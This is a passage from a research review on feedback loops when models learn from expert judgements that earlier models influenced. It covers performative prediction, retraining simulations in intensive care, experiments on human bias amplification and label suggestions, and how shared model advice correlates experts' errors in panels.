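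The curve can meet the diagonal in several places. Suppose they meet at 60, 75 and 90, and the curve lies below the diagonal between 60 and 75 and above it between 75 and 90. A hospital whose first model scores 74 will fall to 60, while one whose first model scores 76 will rise to 90, even if their doctors are equally good. In both hospitals the doctors and model would eventually agree, and neither hospital could tell from that agreement whether it had reached 60 or 90.

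No model trained on expert judgement copies its labels perfectly. In an appendix, Sühr and colleagues represent this by tilting the diagonal. If copying loses quality, people have to improve on the model enough to offset the loss just to keep the system at the same level. But copying can also gain quality, as in judgemental bootstrapping, where the model drops the experts' random errors. The system could then improve even if people added nothing.

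The second complication is that the effects of using earlier models may carry over. The framework uses the same curve in every round, which is right only if people react to a model of a given kind and quality in the same way however many earlier models they have used. If long use has changed the experts' own judgement or made them less practised, the curve will have moved, and a stable point calculated from this year's curve may not exist next year.

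### The knapsack experiment

Sühr and colleagues estimated part of a curve using their packing puzzle, the knapsack problem. Each puzzle had 18 items with different weights and values. Participants had three minutes to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The researchers scored each answer as a percentage of the best possible value. Picking items at random until the knapsack is full scores about 60%.

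The participants were lay people in the UK, recruited online, and 97% of them had never heard of the problem. The researchers analysed 1,289 of the 1,408 who finished, excluding those who had reloaded the page or used the back button. Some participants worked alone, while others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%.

Under the same payment scheme, people scored 90.9% working alone, 89.4% with the worst model and 92.6% with the best. They beat the worst model's own score by about 17.5 percentage points, but the best model's by only 0.5, which was not statistically significant. The paper's estimated stable point is 92%. If its curve is right, a company could start with any model between 72% and 92% and reach that point after enough retraining.

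The researchers did not retrain any model. They trained all six on optimal solutions from a computer, not on people's answers, because running the study again after each new model would have been expensive. They measured how people reacted to each model once, then inferred the path from one model to the next by drawing straight lines between the six points. They acknowledge that models trained on human answers would be unlikely to follow the same path.

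The climb from 72% to 92% is also less encouraging than it looks, because the process would end less than two percentage points above people working alone. Most of the climb would happen in the first round, since a model that copied the answers people gave with the worst model would already score about 89%. Those answers were good because people could pack a knapsack well without help and poor suggestions mostly didn't mislead them.

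Unlike doctors, participants could also see the total value of their own selection and of the model's, so they could have submitted whichever was higher, but they often didn't. As the models got better, people followed them more often, but when they departed from a suggestion, they were more likely to submit something worse. If they had always picked the better of the two, the curve and the stable point would both have been higher. Larger bonuses didn't improve the performance of people working alone, so carelessness about money probably doesn't explain these choices.

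A radiologist has no number on her screen that shows whether her reading is better than the model's, so her curve could be much lower than the one for knapsacks, and it could fall below the diagonal for good models. The experiment didn't test models above 92%, so even for knapsacks we don't know whether people would lower the performance of a nearly perfect model. The stable point also depends on the measure. When only perfectly packed knapsacks were counted, people improved significantly on all six models, and the curve didn't meet the diagonal in the tested range.

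### Stable and right are different things

Sühr and colleagues built on a branch of machine-learning theory about predictions that change the data they are later tested on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the field its name and its main definitions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. In their framework, a model with parameters θ produces its own data, D(θ), once it is deployed. Its performative risk is its average error on those data:

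PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The obvious way to handle changing data is to keep retraining the model, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its use produces returns the same model, because no other model would have a lower average error on that data.

"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) proves that retraining approaches a stable point if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a sufficiently small change in the data. Under these conditions, the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If any of them fails, retraining may never settle.

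They also show that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) gives an example in which developers might prefer a stable model whose risk is not the lowest. The model estimates what would happen to a patient if no model were in use. It is stable because developers who correct for its influence when they re-estimate it will get roughly the same model each time. But once doctors act on its warnings, fewer of the predicted events occur, so its error on the new data is larger than it could be. A doctor deciding whether to intervene may still find this forecast more useful than one that assumes she will intervene.

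An expert-trained model can have the lowest possible performative risk and still be wrong about every patient. If doctors copy every output, the model's predictions become the labels, so any model is stable and has a performative risk of zero. Sühr and colleagues therefore measure quality separately, against the truth.

### Does retraining find its way back?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about the loop. Moritz Hardt, who also co-wrote *Performative Prediction*, assumes that the average label for a case has two parts:

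average label = α × (stable signal) + β × (the current model's prediction)

The stable signal is whatever the model doesn't influence. For example, a video platform might predict how long people will watch each video and display those with high predictions more prominently. The video's quality is the stable signal, and the extra viewing that comes from prominent display is the model's influence.

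A new model fitted to these labels will equal α times the signal plus β times the old model. If β is between 0 and 1, the first model's influence is multiplied by β every round, so it fades and leaves a model proportional to the signal, even if the signal is weak. If 90% of each label came from the model and 10% from the signal (β = 0.9), an initial error would fall to a tenth of its size after about 22 rounds, compared with five rounds if β were 0.6.

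Without carry-over, the illustration at the beginning of this section has the same form, with the experts' unassisted judgement as the stable signal, α = 1 − w and β = w. The model returns to the experts' 50 unless they copy its output completely.

Hardt also considers influence so strong that β is greater than 1, which would make the predictions grow without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for large predictions, a technique called regularisation. A penalty of size δ divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, so the predictions settle with retraining if β is less than 1 + δ. Engineers normally use regularisation to help a model generalise from limited data, but here they would use it to keep retraining stable.

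However, retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. In his simplest case, the model ends up ranking videos correctly by quality, but its predicted viewing times are too high or too low. That may be good enough for a platform that only needs to decide what to show first, but not for estimating bone age in months or reporting that 47% of colleagues would choose a trial.

If the model's influence varies from case to case, it can even rank cases wrongly. Suppose the average patient has a risk score of 0, and doctors working without the model would give each of two patients a score of 50. With the model, they give its prediction a weight of 0.6 for the first patient and 0.9 for the second, and developers apply a small penalty of 0.1. Hardt's formula for varying influence then gives final predictions of 40 for the first and 25 for the second. The model would underestimate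 both patients' risk, especially that of the second, for whom the doctors rely on it more.

A bigger difficulty is that a stable signal may not exist. When experts supply the labels, the only candidate is their unassisted judgement, and carry-over means that the model influences this too. In the illustration, the first model's influence never disappears completely. Hardt allows the signal to change over time and shows that if it settles, the model will settle in the same place. But this is equally true whether the experts settle at 50 or at 52. Even without the model's influence, the signal would consist of what the experts believe, including any bias they all share.

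Hardt shows that developers can work out the signal from three consecutive models, before retraining settles. Without carry-over, the model in the illustration goes from 60 to 56 to 53.6. The second change is 0.6 times the first, so β is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × 60 from 56 leaves 20, and dividing that by 1 − 0.6 gives 50, the experts' own judgement.

With carry-over, the model goes from 60 to 56 to 54, and the same calculation gives a β of 0.5 and a signal of 52. This correctly predicts where the model will end up, but developers would wrongly conclude that 52 is what the experts thought before they saw the model. Hardt warns that the method needs extra assumptions when the signal or the model's influence changes between rounds, and developers can't tell from three models alone whether either has changed.

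The paper applies the same idea to language models trained on a mixture of human text and text from earlier models. The same arithmetic applies to a hospital where some labels come from doctors working alone and others are copies of the model's output. Suppose half of each round's new labels come from doctors whom the model has never influenced. If developers train only on the latest round, the first model's errors halve each round and are below a tenth of their original size after four rounds. If they keep all the old data, the errors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching a tenth could take over a hundred rounds.

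These results assume unlimited data, so nothing disappears by chance. With limited data, a rare finding can be missing from one round's sample and then from every later one. In Hardt's equations, a model trained only on its own output doesn't change at all, but the language models that He and colleagues trained that way lost most of their vocabulary within four generations.

### When a false alarm becomes a label

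The most detailed simulations of retraining in medicine use models trained on outcomes. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Their models predicted which patients would die. No clinicians took part, and the models never influenced a real patient's care.

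The simulation imitates self-fulfilling forecasts, in which a model predicts death, doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies as a result. The researchers changed a patient's label from "survived" to "died" whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated doctor trusted it. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. Deaths that the model fails to predict don't change the record, because a patient who would die despite treatment still dies. The corrupted labels therefore all push the model in the same direction, like the constant 1-point error in the illustration.

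When the simulation did not change the labels, models updated every year predicted deaths much better than a model not updated since 1997. But when the simulation used false alarms as labels, the old model did better.

The usual performance measure, the AUC, could miss the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. In a run with logistic regression, a fairly simple model, the AUC stayed almost level through 50 updates while the false-alarm rate kept rising from 20%. This fits Hardt's conclusion that rankings change less under retraining than absolute values do, although his equations describe a different set-up.

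After each update, the researchers had also reset the alarm threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back to its target. They used records that included the corrupted labels, as a hospital would have to, so many false alarms counted as correct predictions. The increase in false alarms showed up only on test patients whose labels the model had never influenced.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined what affects the speed of the deterioration. Most of these simulations assume the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. With an initial false-alarm rate of 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, and this time the AUC fell as well. Logistic regression was partly protected because it could not fit the corrupted labels as closely as the larger network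 could. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference.

How often developers updated the model mattered little if they kept all the earlier data. If they trained only on a moving window of recent cases, frequent updates did more harm because corrupted labels soon made up a large share of the window. Retraining on only the previous year's data was also one of the worst options in the 2020 simulations, although it is a sensible way to keep up with changes in a hospital when there is no feedback.

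In both Hardt's results and the intensive-care simulations, keeping old data preserves the starting point. This was useful in the simulations because the starting labels were correct, but in Hardt's results it slows the correction of a bad first model. A hospital that begins with a model trained to another country's standards might therefore be better off discarding its old data. To decide, it would need to know whether its first labels were better than its later ones.

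Feedback can worsen a model's bias even while its average accuracy improves. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) trained a classifier of small images over 90 rounds, as the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The model labelled either 50% or 80% of the new images. Average accuracy rose by 2.4 points when the model labelled 50% and by 1.6 points when it labelled 80%. The model's bias towards labelling pictures as dogs also grew, and it grew faster at 80%. Average accuracy still rose because the benefit of more data outweighed the effect of the bias.

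In these simulations, wrong predictions influence the data that later appears to confirm them. Models trained on outcomes can also have the opposite problem, where a correct prediction looks wrong because people acted on it, as when extra care prevents a predicted readmission. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment can leave the new score badly calibrated, meaning that its stated risks don't match the real ones. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses has less of this problem, since successful treatment doesn't erase the diagnosis from the record.

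The intensive-care mechanism may be easier to trigger in expert-trained models, because a false diagnosis becomes a label as soon as a doctor accepts it. In intensive care, a false prediction of death becomes a label only if doctors change the treatment and the patient then dies. But the worst-case assumption that doctors accept every false alarm is too pessimistic, since even residents in the otoendoscopy study rejected some of the recommendations that differed from their own diagnosis.

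In both papers, Adam and colleagues also simulate doctors who sometimes disagree with the model. In the first, false alarms rose much more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time. The model's initial false-alarm rate mattered much more than the doctors' rate. In the second, overruling half of the false alarms at random protected the model better than a stricter threshold that halved their number. A stricter threshold removes only borderline false alarms, while random overruling also corrects some that the model was confident about. If real doctors mostly overrule borderline cases, they will protect the model less than the simulation suggests.

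The 2020 paper also simulated doctors who trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate rose. This slowed the deterioration of one type of model but not of another. The researchers calculated the false-alarm rate from the original, uncorrupted records, which gave the simulated doctors information that real ones would lack. Doctors judging the model by its recent record would have seen many of its false alarms listed as correct predictions, and might have trusted it more.

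## What have experiments on the whole loop found?

Simulations of retraining rely on assumptions about how people will respond to a model. In a few experiments, researchers have instead trained a model on people's answers and then shown its output to people, sometimes the same people who gave the answers.

### A small bias in reading faces

The best-known example is Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They recruited members of the public through an online platform, so the results concern lay people rather than domain experts.

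Fifty participants looked at sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad expression with a happy one in known proportions, so every set had a correct answer. Half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of about three percentage points. The bias fell from 6.7 points in the first quarter of the session to 1.9 points afterwards.

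The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of program often used to classify images, on all 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were more sad. It answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time, a bias toward that answer about five times as large as in the people whose answers it was trained on.

Next, fifty new participants judged 150 sets on their own, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300, and for each of these they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed 32.72% of their answers when the network disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment, participants who saw nobody else's answer changed their own 3.97% of the time.

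The participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set, changed too. "More sad" made up 50.72% of them in the first of six blocks and 61.44% in the last. By then participants had moved about three quarters of the way from their own starting rate to the network's, a carry-over (c) of about 0.75. In the experiments on errors inherited from a biased aid, c was only 0.14 to 0.28, but those researchers removed the aid before measuring c. Glickman and Sharot's participants were still seeing the network's answers, and nobody tested them later without the network.

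### Why the network exaggerated the bias

Glickman and Sharot suspected that the network was using the bias to predict noisy labels better. To check, they trained it on other sets of labels with the same small bias but different amounts of noise.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
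| Correct answers, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A bias of 50 points means that the network answered "more sad" every time, which was the best it could do with random labels. If 53% of the labels are "more sad" and the pictures give no clue to which ones, always answering "more sad" matches 53% of them. Giving that answer at random 53% of the time would match only about 50%. People's answers fall between the two extremes. When the faces are clearly sad or happy, a slight bias makes little difference, but in close cases it can determine the network's answer every time.

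Judgemental bootstrapping also works by removing noise, which makes the model more accurate than the expert it copies. Removing noise may have made this network both more accurate and more biased. It gave the correct answer for 66% of the test sets, while the people who supplied its labels did so for 63%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the result shows that a model can be at least as accurate as the people it learned from and much more biased.

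The exaggeration also depends on the network having to choose one answer. A model that reports percentages, as BAIT does, could output 53% for a close case. The bias would grow only if someone turned that percentage into a recommendation, for example by treating anything above 50% as advice to operate.

### Is it the AI, or the belief that it is an AI?

People influence one another too, so Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. A second group of fifty people studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets of faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another fifty people then saw the second group's answers.

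This comparison changes two things at once, because the people's answers were less biased than the network's and participants knew the answers came from people. The researchers therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
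| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants changed their answers at least about twice as often when they believed they were dealing with an AI. But how biased they became also depended on how biased the answers they saw were. Those who saw people's answers labelled as an AI's changed their own almost as often as those who saw the network's answers, yet their bias rose by less than half as much. A hospital that tracked only how often doctors changed their minds would learn how much they deferred to a model, but could miss how much their own judgement was changing.

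Glickman and Sharot accept that learning the network's bias could be perfectly rational for participants who believed an AI was better than they were at reading faces.

### Accurate advice and other tasks

The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going from left to right. They did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one gave estimates about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was noisy but not biased. The researchers had programmed these responses directly, so none of the algorithms had learned from people. Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, participants gave their own and decided how much weight to put on the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

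With the accurate algorithm, the average error in participants' own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high, about 8% of the way to the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged about 5 points and grew over time. In a similar follow-up with the accurate algorithm, people kept getting more accurate.

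Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. Asking experts whether a model has affected them may therefore miss the harmful influence of a biased model.

The last task used Stable Diffusion, a commercial program that millions of people use to generate images from text. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men, well above their share of the profession. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these images. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect is smaller than in the faces task, and participants may have taken the images as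 a hint about what the researchers wanted.

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their faces experiment shows the first round of such a process. They did not train a second network on answers influenced by the first, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. A second network would have had more biased labels to learn from, but people working alone corrected much of their bias within a single session, and some of that correction might have reached the labels.

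### When the model learns from the person it advises

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues retrained a model on judgements it had influenced. The task was to label German tweets about the pandemic as supporting the government's measures, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally or having nothing to do with them. Four researchers labelled 200 tweets, and the team trained a language model on those labels.

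Twenty-one social science students with no experience of such work then labelled 100 tweets in each of two rounds. Seven students received no suggestions, and seven received suggestions from the original model in both rounds. The other seven received suggestions from the original model in the first round. In the second, each received them from a personal version, which the team had retrained on the researchers' labels and that student's own. The team later excluded one student in this group for accepting almost every suggestion and spending less than a second per tweet.

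After about 40 of a student's labels, each personal model differed from the original on at least ten suggestions. But the share of suggestions students accepted barely changed on average, going from 68% to 69% with the retrained models and from 73% to 72% with the static one. The researchers conclude that retraining did not generally amplify bias.

Students varied widely around the average, and more so once they began using the personal models. One student accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted. Another, whose model had stayed closer to the original, accepted more than anyone else in the group. With only six or seven students in each group, a modest effect in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

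A constant acceptance rate is also weak evidence that judgement hasn't drifted. A model that has learned a student's mistakes will suggest them again, and the student can accept them at the same rate as before. Accuracy would be a better test, but the researchers measured it on 60 of the 200 tweets they had used to build the original model. That model's suggestions for the static group matched the researchers' labels on 97% of these 60 tweets, but it was right on only 68% of tweets outside its training data. The accuracy test therefore contained few of the errors that students needed to resist.

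On those 60 tweets, students without suggestions chose the same label as the researchers 71% of the time, compared with 91% for the static group and 83% for the group with retrained models. The static and retrained groups already differed by six points in the first round, when both used the original model, so retraining can't explain most of the eight-point gap between them.

Models trained on the assisted students' labels also reproduced the researchers' labels better than models trained on the unassisted students' labels did. The novice students had apparently learned some of what the researchers knew from the suggestions, which made their labels better training data. In this case the model's influence on its future labels was useful, at least by the standard of the researchers who had trained it.

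### Experts advised by a model of themselves

Beck and colleagues' students had much to learn from their model, but experts who already know the task might react differently. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) tested nine such experts, five in medicine and four in teaching. The experts read university students' justifications of a diagnosis and marked the steps in the reasoning, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. After the experts had labelled hundreds of these texts without help, the researchers trained a model for each field on those labels and gave the models' suggestions to five of the experts. The other four continued without suggestions.

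This is close to the situation of a doctor using an expert-trained model, since the experts received a summary of their own group's past judgements. The researchers found no noteworthy bias, but they had told the experts to accept only suggestions that matched what they would have marked anyway. A busy hospital might not give that instruction or be able to enforce it.

The two teaching experts who received suggestions showed signs of convergence. Their agreement with each other rose from 0.64 before the suggestions to 0.75 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the two who received no suggestions rose from 0.65 to 0.69. Agreement across the two pairs barely changed, from 0.65 to 0.68, so the assisted experts moved closer to each other without moving much closer to their unassisted colleagues. With only two people in each group, this could be due to the individuals rather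 than the suggestions. In medicine, the suggestions made little difference.

Schulz and colleagues also compared ways of updating a model as new labels arrive. But every model that advised the experts had learned only from labels they had made before the suggestions began, so the experts never received advice based on labels that the suggestions had influenced.

### What clinicians left unmarked

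In the faces task, the network gave an answer for every set. Many real systems flag only some things, and an expert may treat a wrong flag very differently from a missing one. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* with 18 American clinicians, though 14 of them were still in their third or fourth year of medical school. All had experience with clinical notes.

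Participants had to find every medical concept in a patient's notes and link it to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In the first stage, they found the concepts themselves, and some saw a list of likely entries for each one. When the list lacked the right entry for a difficult term, these participants searched further more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers had secretly removed an entry that the list would normally have included, participants searched only 73% of the time and often settled for a poor match. They seem to have learned where the system was weak and to have checked less where it was usually right.

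In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the system had already marked many of the concepts. The system matched the text to names in the vocabulary, so it had not learned from these clinicians. When it had marked a real concept but linked it to the wrong entry, the typical participant left the mistake in place only 17% of the time. This rate ranged from 8% to 58% across individuals, and their performance in the first stage did not predict it.

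Participants who received suggestions were less thorough about concepts the system had not marked, finding a median of 58% of them, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Only three people worked without suggestions in this stage, so a more convincing comparison is between each participant's two stages. Those who received suggestions found 12% fewer of these concepts on average than in the first stage, while those who didn't found 4% more. Participants didn't notice the change. In the exit survey, all of them said the suggestions had made it easier to find the remaining concepts.

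These omissions matter for retraining because, when developers train a model to find concepts in text, any unmarked phrase counts as an example of something to ignore. If a clinician overlooks a concept because the system didn't flag it, the training data for the next model will count the system's omission as correct.

The problem was worst for compound terms such as "RV thrombus", a blood clot in the right ventricle of the heart. Participants without suggestions marked a median of 64% of the compound terms that the system had missed, while those with suggestions marked 31%. A simple model that gives whichever answer is more common in its training data, as the network did with random labels, would learn to mark these terms if trained on the first group's notes and to ignore them if trained on the second group's. In the second case, the next group of clinicians would again see no suggestions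 for these terms. A real model would also use the surrounding words, so the difference would be less sharp, but its errors would tend in the same direction.

Retraining could improve other parts of the same system. Clinicians corrected most of the wrong links, so the next model would have better examples of links to learn from. If developers then tested it against the clinicians' new labels, they would see the links improve, but many of the missed concepts would not count as errors.

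Levy and colleagues warn that this feedback loop is a risk, but they did not retrain the system or observe the loop themselves. The participants also worked on old notes, and no patient's care depended on what they did.

### When people know that they are teaching a model

In the experiments described so far, people changed their labels because they saw a model's output. They can also change how they label before seeing any output, as soon as they know a model will learn from their labels.

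*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people play the ultimatum game differently when told that their choices will train an AI. In this game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants, recruited online, always played the second role and received offers of $1 to $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. Another 103 played without being told this.

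Participants who thought they were training an AI gave up money by rejecting more of the offers below $4, but they responded no differently to fairer offers. They might have done this to get better offers themselves later, so in a second experiment, some participants were told that only other people would encounter the AI. These participants also rejected more unfair offers. The sums were tiny, as participants received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. We can't assume that people would make large sacrifices for the same reason.

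Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. When participants later played again, after hearing that their choices would no longer train the AI, those who had trained it kept up their changed behaviour. The researchers interpret this as habit. It resembles carry-over, except that no model had advised the participants.

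Doctors who judge invented cases for a BAIT model are in a similar position, because they know colleagues may later see a summary of their choices. A doctor might choose what she thinks doctors ought to do rather than what she would do on the ward. For a decision about values, that could make the model a better guide to what she would endorse on reflection. But if the display gave the share of colleagues who would make each decision, that figure would be misleading. The ultimatum game can't show how large this effect would be among doctors.

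### How much of the loop did each study close?

| Study | Participants | What the model learned from | Did its output reach people? | Did researchers retrain it on answers it had influenced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | Lay people | Earlier participants' answers | Yes, new participants | No |
| Beck and colleagues | Students new to the task | Researchers' labels, then also each student's own | Yes | Yes, and the new versions advised the same students |
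| Schulz and colleagues | Experts in medicine and teaching | The same group's earlier labels | Yes, five of the nine experts | Not for any model that advised them |
| Levy and colleagues | Clinicians, mostly medical students | No human labels; it matched text to a vocabulary | Yes | No |
| Treiman and colleagues | Lay people | Participants' choices, according to their instructions | Not as advice | No |

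Only Beck and colleagues retrained a model on labels that a model had influenced and then gave the new version to the people who had supplied those labels. Their study had only two rounds, and the participants were novices. The researchers in the knapsack study never retrained a model. The companies behind the Dutch therapy models retrained them but did not measure how the new versions changed the therapists.

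Other work covers more rounds but addresses different questions. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) had participants give a system feedback over three rounds and told some of them that it would update between rounds. It measured their trust in the system and how accurate they thought it was, rather than whether their own judgement changed. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* is closer to professional practice. It describes a system in which experts and models repeatedly exchange feedback while classifying messages from online forums about hacking and drug trafficking. Its aim was to design a way for both to learn, not to test whether the experts drift.

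No published study appears to have followed working experts through several rounds of model retraining and tested their unassisted judgement along the way.

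## What happens to disagreement within a group of experts?

Experts who use the same model tend to make more similar judgements, as specialists did when they assessed bone age with AI assistance. Their combined judgement can become less accurate even when each expert becomes more accurate.

Suppose five radiologists read the same X-ray and the hospital uses the average of their estimates. If one estimate is eight months too high and another is eight months too low, the errors cancel out. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which reviews earlier research on combining advice, notes that the benefit is especially large when the opinions are independent. If all five radiologists have seen the same model's output and it is too high, their estimates will probably all be too high, and averaging can't correct that.

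The radiologists might not realise this has happened. Colleagues who discuss a case know they have influenced one another, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single source that many people consult privately. Five doctors who have never spoken about a patient could easily think their opinions are independent.

### The error of a panel

Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of one expert's errors, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two experts. ρ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the average of n judgements is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². This simplifies to:

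variance of the average = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

Adding experts shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose that without a model each expert's typical error (σ) is 10 months and the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.2. For five experts, the variance of their average is 100 × (0.16 + 0.2) = 36, so the panel's typical error is 6 months. Now suppose a model cuts each expert's typical error to 8 months but raises the correlation to 0.8. The variance is then 64 × (0.04 + 0.8), or about 54, and the panel's typical error rises to 7.3 months.

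| Experts whose readings are averaged | Typical error without the model | Typical error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| Very many | 4.5 | 7.2 |

The model helps the patient when one radiologist reads the X-ray, makes almost no difference when two do, and harms the patient when three or more do. This result depends on how far the correlation rises. If it rose only to 0.4, the panel of five would do slightly better with the model.

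The last row also matters for retraining. Fitting a model to many experts' labels in effect averages them, at least where the experts' errors recur in similar cases. The error remaining after averaging would be about 7.2 months with assisted judgements, however many labels the developers collected, compared with about 4.5 months with unassisted ones.

These numbers would arise if the model's typical error was 11.5 months, unrelated to the experts' errors, and every expert gave its estimate a weight of 0.6. That weight is too high even for an expert working alone, who would do best with about 0.43. The panel would do best if each expert used only about 0.21, because averaging reduces the experts' own errors but not the model's error, which they all share. A weight that is sensible for each expert can therefore be too high for the group.

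The same model could help if the panel counted it only once. If the five experts read the X-ray without the model and the hospital then averaged all six readings, including the model's, the typical error would be about 5.4 months. Some evidence supports this kind of mixing. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of human experts and AI systems diagnosed significantly more accurately than groups of only one or the other.

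### Does this happen to real groups?

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that an AI doesn't. In the experiments, AI advice made people's answers more accurate and more alike, but their unique knowledge declined.

In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI advice were far less effective than groups without it. Personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups, which supports the idea that the harm came from everyone getting the same advice.

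A more recent paper, *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments that had a different result. The participants were medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, novices who were being taught to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. The AI was outcome-trained, on more than 40,000 cases diagnosed by examining tissue. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a workshop on ten cases and then diagnosed 30 scans. Some had the AI's help only in the workshop, some only while diagnosing, some in both and some in neither.

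The researchers measured the effect on groups by forming every possible committee of three within each condition and taking its majority decision. The committees existed only in the analysis, so their members never discussed a case. The researchers then compared the committees' accuracy with what the same people would have achieved if their errors had been independent. For example, three people who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority 78% of the time.

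| AI assistance | One trainee correct | Majority of three correct | Majority expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The gap between the last two columns measures how much the committees lost because their members made the same mistakes. It was smallest for trainees who saw the AI's output on each scan, at about two percentage points, compared with five for trainees who never had the AI. If the AI had made the trainees who saw its output all alike, their gap should have been the largest.

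The likely reason is that the trainees already shared many of their mistakes. When someone in the group without AI got a scan wrong, an average of 47 of the other 83 got it wrong too. If that group's errors had been spread at random over the scans, the figure would have been about 27, so some scans evidently misled most people. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans and could therefore correct many of the shared mistakes. When it was wrong, the trainees rejected its classification about two thirds of the time, so they didn't simply replace their own mistakes with the AI's.

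The workshop made the trainees slightly more alike. Those who had the AI only in the workshop were more accurate than those who never had it, but the gap grew from 5.1 to 6.4 points. Everyone had learned from the same ten annotated cases. Even so, the first group's committees were more accurate than the committees without AI.

In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the last 15. On those last scans, their committees were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for trainees who had never had the AI, and the gap was again smaller. The benefit carried over to work without the AI, at least within a single exercise.

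A shared model doesn't always harm a group. It does more harm when the experts' errors were nearly independent before they used it, when the group is large, and when people can't tell which recommendations are wrong. He and colleagues studied small committees of novices using a good outcome-trained model, so their conditions were favourable on all three counts. An expert-trained model would be less likely to correct mistakes that most experts make, since it would have learned those mistakes from them.

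### Learning from people who disagree

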